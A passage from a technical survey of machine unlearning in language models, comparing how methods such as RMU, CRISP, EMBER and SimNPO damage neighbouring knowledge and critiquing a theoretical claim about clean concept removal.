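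Erasing everything about Harry Potter would be a different problem from erasing 200 facts about him. Facts about Ginny's parents would also be targets, so there would be no reason to preserve them, and most of the facts from which a model could infer any one erased fact would be removed too. But a developer using a text-based method would have to cover thousands of facts, and the list of 4,122 includes only those the extraction found in the books. A concept-level method could avoid the list if its edit removed all of them, which a full set of inference questions would test.

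## Damage to neighbouring knowledge

If an edited model fails on reworded questions, new formats and inferences about Harry Potter, it may have lost the concept, or the edit may have damaged much else as well. Evaluations therefore need a damage score as well as a forgetting score. A damage score is also uninformative alone, because an edit that changes nothing does no damage.

Most studies check for damage with MMLU, which averages accuracy over 57 subjects. Suppose an edit cuts accuracy in one of them from 60% to the 25% expected from guessing. If all subjects count equally, the average falls by 35/57, or about 0.6 points, which most readers would dismiss as noise. Yet that subject could be the one closest to the target, which is where Gandikota and colleagues found losses after ELM.

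Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured what happens between the target and general knowledge. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, retrieved related Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about the articles, about 353,000 in all. For a topic $c$, the ripple effect at semantic distance $x$ is the average loss of accuracy on concepts $c'$ at that distance:

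$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c') = x}\left[\mathrm{Acc}_{before}(c') - \mathrm{Acc}_{after}(c')\right]$$

They applied this to the Llama3-8B-Instruct models that Che and colleagues had unlearned with eight methods. All eight lost the most accuracy close to the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the distance grew, while gradient difference caused a steep drop that persisted at every distance. The two methods had scored within a point of each other on WMDP biology, so their models had forgotten about equally, and the comparison favours ELM, the concept-level method. However, ELM's lead author also worked on this benchmark.

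### Similar subjects in the EMBER study

Suslik and colleagues tested near neighbours of 18 concepts, with 50 test questions on similar subjects for each. After losing Harry Potter, a model should still know which wizard in Tolkien's books is famous for fireworks. After losing COVID-19, it should still know which virus spreads through the bite of a rabid animal. The results for Gemma-2-2B, in percent, were:

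| Method | Erased concept, open questions | Similar subjects, open questions | Similar subjects, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.3 | 81.9 | 89.2 | 54.2 |
| RMU | 7.3 | 46.0 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| CRISP | 2.1 | 41.9 | 70.9 | 52.6 |
| SNMF | 12.9 | 48.2 | 69.9 | 48.4 |
| RMU + EMBER | 12.0 | 63.8 | 80.8 | 51.8 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 10.1 | 69.1 | 82.0 | 53.2 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 9.7 | 59.6 | 77.8 | 51.0 |

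CRISP lowered Gemma's score by 1.6 points on MMLU and by 40 points on open questions about neighbouring subjects. RMU lowered the same scores by 3.9 and 36 points. Both methods removed close to half of the model's ability to answer questions about those subjects. MMLU alone would have made the harm from both look small, and CRISP look less harmful than RMU.

The damage also depends on the question format, just as retained knowledge did in Ye and colleagues' benchmark. After correction for guessing, Gemma kept 71% of its multiple-choice score on similar subjects under CRISP, but only 51% of its open-question score. The multiple-choice tuning evidently did little to protect written answers about these subjects.

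Adding EMBER reversed much of the loss. The researchers searched for new settings after adding it, and because the embedding edit erased some of the target knowledge, the search could presumably choose a weaker, less damaging version of the other method.

Part of this improvement comes from forgetting less. With EMBER added, open-question accuracy on the erased concept rose from 2.1% to 10.1% for CRISP and from 7.3% to 12.0% for RMU. These increases are small compared with the gains of 27 and 18 points on similar subjects, but they mean that the methods are not being compared at equal forgetting. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem, because both combinations erased more of the concept and did less damage to neighbouring knowledge. SNMF also improved on both measures, in both question formats and both models.

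### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

The most reliable way to compare methods is to run each at several strengths and plot damage against forgetting. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, did this with four to six settings per method, then compared damage at one fixed level of forgetting. They stopped training soon after a model became worse at predicting the forget texts than a model that had never seen such texts, because any further decline is damage rather than forgetting.

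Suslik and colleagues report only one chosen setting per method, so the best we can do is to pick out methods that happened to forget about equally. Their experiment on eight concepts offers four such methods in Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy on open questions about the erased concept is almost the same, but the damage is not:

| Method | Erased concept, open | Similar subjects, open | Similar subjects, multiple choice | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
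|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5 | 78.5 | 87.2 | 65.0 | 1.96 |
| RMU | 4.8 | 39.5 | 74.8 | 63.1 | 1.95 |
| CRISP | 5.5 | 34.2 | 72.8 | 59.7 | 1.93 |
| PISCES | 5.3 | 40.0 | 82.0 | 61.9 | 1.66 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 4.8 | 55.2 | 72.5 | 61.4 | 1.93 |

On open-ended questions about similar subjects, SNMF with EMBER leads by 15 points, but it comes last when the same questions are multiple-choice. PISCES leads on the multiple-choice version by seven points, and RMU does best on MMLU. Each score for similar subjects comes from 400 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the two leads on these questions are too large to ignore.

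Methods that cause equal forgetting in one question format can also cause unequal forgetting in another. PISCES scored well on multiple-choice questions about similar subjects, but it also caused much less forgetting in that format. Llama correctly answered twice as many multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts after PISCES as after RMU.

SNMF shows how much this matters even within one method. Whether Suslik and colleagues tuned it on multiple-choice or open questions, Llama scored 10.0% on open questions about the erased concepts. On open questions about similar subjects, it scored 69.2% after open-question tuning but only 46.2% after multiple-choice tuning. However, open-question tuning left far more of the erased knowledge accessible through multiple choice. Much of the extra damage from multiple-choice tuning came from making the model forget even when it could see the answer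 options.

Concept-level methods can heavily damage neighbouring knowledge, but the study did not include gradient ascent or NPO, so we can't tell whether text-based methods would have done more damage.

### Fluency

AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions. Suslik and colleagues had another language model score the answers for fluency and for how well they followed the instruction, and averaged the two scores. Nearly every method scored within 0.06 of the original model. PISCES was the exception, falling from 1.96 to 1.66 in Llama and from 1.95 to 1.83 in Gemma.

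This qualifies the earlier finding that PISCES leaves models fluent. When the researchers tuned PISCES on open questions instead of multiple choice, its score in Llama was about 1.9. Suppressing the concept's words does little to stop a model from choosing an answer by its letter, so tuning on multiple choice probably led to settings strong enough to disturb ordinary writing.

Like MMLU, AlpacaEval can miss damage to neighbouring knowledge because few of its instructions concern the erased concept or anything near it. RMU left Gemma's AlpacaEval score unchanged at 1.95, but after RMU erased Harry Potter, Gemma answered a question about who Rowling is by repeating itself in a loop. Damage can also occur in fluent answers. After RMU erased COVID-19 from Llama, the model defined a virus as something that replicates only in animal cells, although many viruses infect plants or bacteria.

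### Removing only the harmful uses

Similar-subject tests are designed for cases where the whole concept should be removed and its neighbours kept. For a subject such as encryption or chemical synthesis, a developer may want to keep the concept and remove only some of its uses. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this harder task, with 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts. The most common concepts are cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation.

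The harmful half of each pair is an answer GPT-3.5 gave to a dangerous request. GPT-5 then wrote a harmless request about the same concept and an answer of similar length. Kale and Harris excluded concepts that are harmful in themselves, such as bioterrorism. They trained each model on both halves, then applied an unlearning method with the harmful halves as the forget set and the harmless halves as the retain set.

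To score the results, another language model rates how harmful the answers to harmful requests are and how helpful the answers to harmless ones are. For each concept $c$, the separation score is the difference:

$$\mathrm{Sep}(c) = \mathrm{Help}_c - \mathrm{Harm}_c$$

A model that produces nothing useful for anybody scores zero, as does one that helps everybody equally. The researchers tested gradient ascent with training on the retain set, SimNPO, RMU, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the harmful tokens. Each cell gives the harm score, the help score and the separation, averaged over all concepts:

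| Model | Original | Trained on both halves | Gradient ascent | SimNPO | RMU | UNDIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.11 / 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.52 / −0.13 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.23 / 0.48 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.21 / 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.08 / 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.11 / 0.08 / −0.03 | 0.20 / 0.61 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.17 / 0.39 / 0.22 |
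| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.06 / 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.71 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.13 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.15 / 0.43 / 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 / 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.59 / −0.06 | 0.08 / 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.27 / 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.52 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.48 / 0.24 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. RMU and the text-based SimNPO had similar results, and in the smallest Qwen model they were almost identical on both harmful and helpful answers. RMU was clearly better only in the largest model. It was better by a smaller margin in Llama, and SimNPO was better in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

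For Llama and the smallest Qwen model, Kale and Harris also trained a reference model on the harmless half alone. It reached a separation of 0.62 in Llama and 0.56 in Qwen, about twice RMU's score. A model trained on the harmless answers and on refusals of the harmful requests reached 0.43 and 0.34, also ahead of every unlearning method. That model had an advantage because its training covered all the harmful prompts, and the test doesn't show whether it could still produce the harmful answers under pressure.

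The model affected which concepts separated well more than the method did. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best concepts for all four methods. In Llama, the best three were always encryption, social engineering and telecommunications. Automation ranked near the top for three methods in Qwen and at the bottom for all four in Llama.

The benchmark has weaknesses. The harmful and harmless answers come from different models, so a method could partly separate them by style. The researchers used the same untuned settings throughout, which matters a lot for methods as sensitive as RMU. The models had also only just learned to give the harmful answers, since the original models scored 0.11 or less for harm. Undoing recent training may be easier than removing something learned throughout pretraining.

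Kale and Harris did not test ELM, CRISP, PISCES, EMBER or ROCR. PISCES and EMBER seem poorly suited to separating harmful answers from harmless ones, because features that represent encryption will do so in both. CRISP looks more promising because it selects features by comparing two collections of text, and a developer could use the harmful and harmless answers as those collections. Whether the model has features that distinguish a particular use of a subject from the subject itself is an open question.

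### Whether clean removal is possible in theory

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that a concept can be removed cleanly when a model encodes it linearly, but that clean removal is mathematically impossible in general. The version published at ICML 2026, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, repeats the claim.

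The linear half comes from *LEACE* (2023). Let $x$ be an internal vector, $z$ a label for the concept, and $r(x) = Px + b$ an edit that multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant. No linear classifier can use the edited vectors to predict the label better than a constant guess exactly when

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(x), z) = P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = 0$$

The edit therefore only has to remove the directions in which the vectors vary together with the label. Yang and colleagues describe the result as full independence from the concept, which is too strong. Suppose one coordinate is +2 or −2 for harmful requests and +1 or −1 for harmless ones, with both signs equally likely. Its covariance with the label is zero, but anyone can still tell the label from its absolute value.

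For the general case, Yang and colleagues allow any function $r$ whose output is statistically independent of the label. They assume that the original vectors carry some information about the label and have finite variance, and they measure damage by the average squared distance the edit moves them, leaving aside an optional weighting:

$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}\,\|r(x) - x\|^2$$

Their theorem says that the least damaging edit of this kind replaces every vector with the overall average $\mu$, which destroys all information. The proof expands the distance into three terms:

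$$J(r) = \mathbb{E}\|r(x) - \mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x - \mu\|^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\langle r(x) - \mu,\; x - \mu\rangle$$

It then sets the last term to zero because $r(x)$ is independent of the label. That step is a mistake, since $r(x)$ can be independent of the label and still depend on everything else in $x$.

A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. The vector has two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first is the concept and the second is everything else. Replacing each vector with the average, (0, 0), gives a damage of 2. Setting only the first coordinate to zero removes the concept completely, leaves the rest unchanged and gives a damage of 1. The example is linear, and even Yang and colleagues hold that clean removal is possible in the linear case.

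A weaker limit does hold. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) separates the concept $C$ from the complementary information $U$ that should survive. If the two are entangled, part of $U$ reveals $C$, and no edit can erase one and perfectly preserve the other. Information theory gives the size of the loss. If the edited vector $r$ contains no information about $C$, then

$$I(r; U) \le H(U) - I(U; C)$$

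where $H(U)$ is the total information in $U$ and $I$ is the information that one quantity gives about another. The unavoidable loss is at least the overlap between the concept and the rest. When the overlap is small, so is this minimum, and the 2026 paper also reports that small departures from independence cause only small losses in practice. What matters is the overlap rather than whether the encoding is linear, although a nonlinear encoding can make a good edit harder to find. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) points out that a linear projection may then have to remove extra dimensions that also hold other information.

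All of this concerns concept erasure in its other sense, removing labels that can be read from internal vectors. Yang and colleagues tested only whether models refuse harmful requests under jailbreak prompts. Their remedy, Concept Concentration, trains a model to name any unsafe concept in a request before answering. With one editing method, it cut the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 44.9% to 10.4%. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain that information, so neither the theorem nor the experiments establish a limit on erasing knowledge from weights.

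Wybitul and colleagues provide more direct evidence that overlap increases the damage from unlearning. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, but let biology articles update only a small, fixed set of weights for a share of the training that varied between models. The larger this share, the more the model's internal vectors for biology separated from those for other subjects. They then made each model forget biology. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one, both with a form of gradient ascent and with RMU. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the least separated model lost only 1.3 times as much as the most separated ones. Losses were larger in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, than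 in the rest.

The changed training may also have altered other properties of the models. But the same pattern appeared under both a text-based loss and RMU, which suggests that part of the damage comes from how the model stores its knowledge and would remain even with a better-defined target.

### When losing a neighbouring fact is correct

Some of these losses can be defended because the neighbouring facts partly belong to the concept, such as what Rowling is famous for or who Ron and Ginny's parents are. Rinberg and colleagues accept that some spread is unavoidable, because a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments.

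This defence doesn't cover most of what Suslik and colleagues measured. Nobody can use facts about Gandalf's fireworks to reconstruct Harry Potter, and one of the questions for the Republic of Ireland asks for the capital of France. A reasonable test is whether a model that had never learned the concept would also lack the fact. A model that had never learned about Harry Potter would still know about Gandalf. The test is harder to apply to hazardous biology, because a model trained without any of the relevant papers would probably also know less ordinary virology, and nobody can afford to train one at full scale to measure the difference.

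Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, count a bad answer as damage only if the original model answered well and the forget texts don't contain the answer. Under this rule, models that had kept their scores on standard benchmarks still got the lowest possible rating on as many as 75.2% of the harmless questions built around keywords from the forget texts. A search for failures on unrelated subjects found a rate of 98.7%, but this doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the search favoured questions that the model answered badly. The researchers tested RMU and three text-based methods, and both kinds caused damage. When they added the damaged questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new gaps appeared elsewhere.
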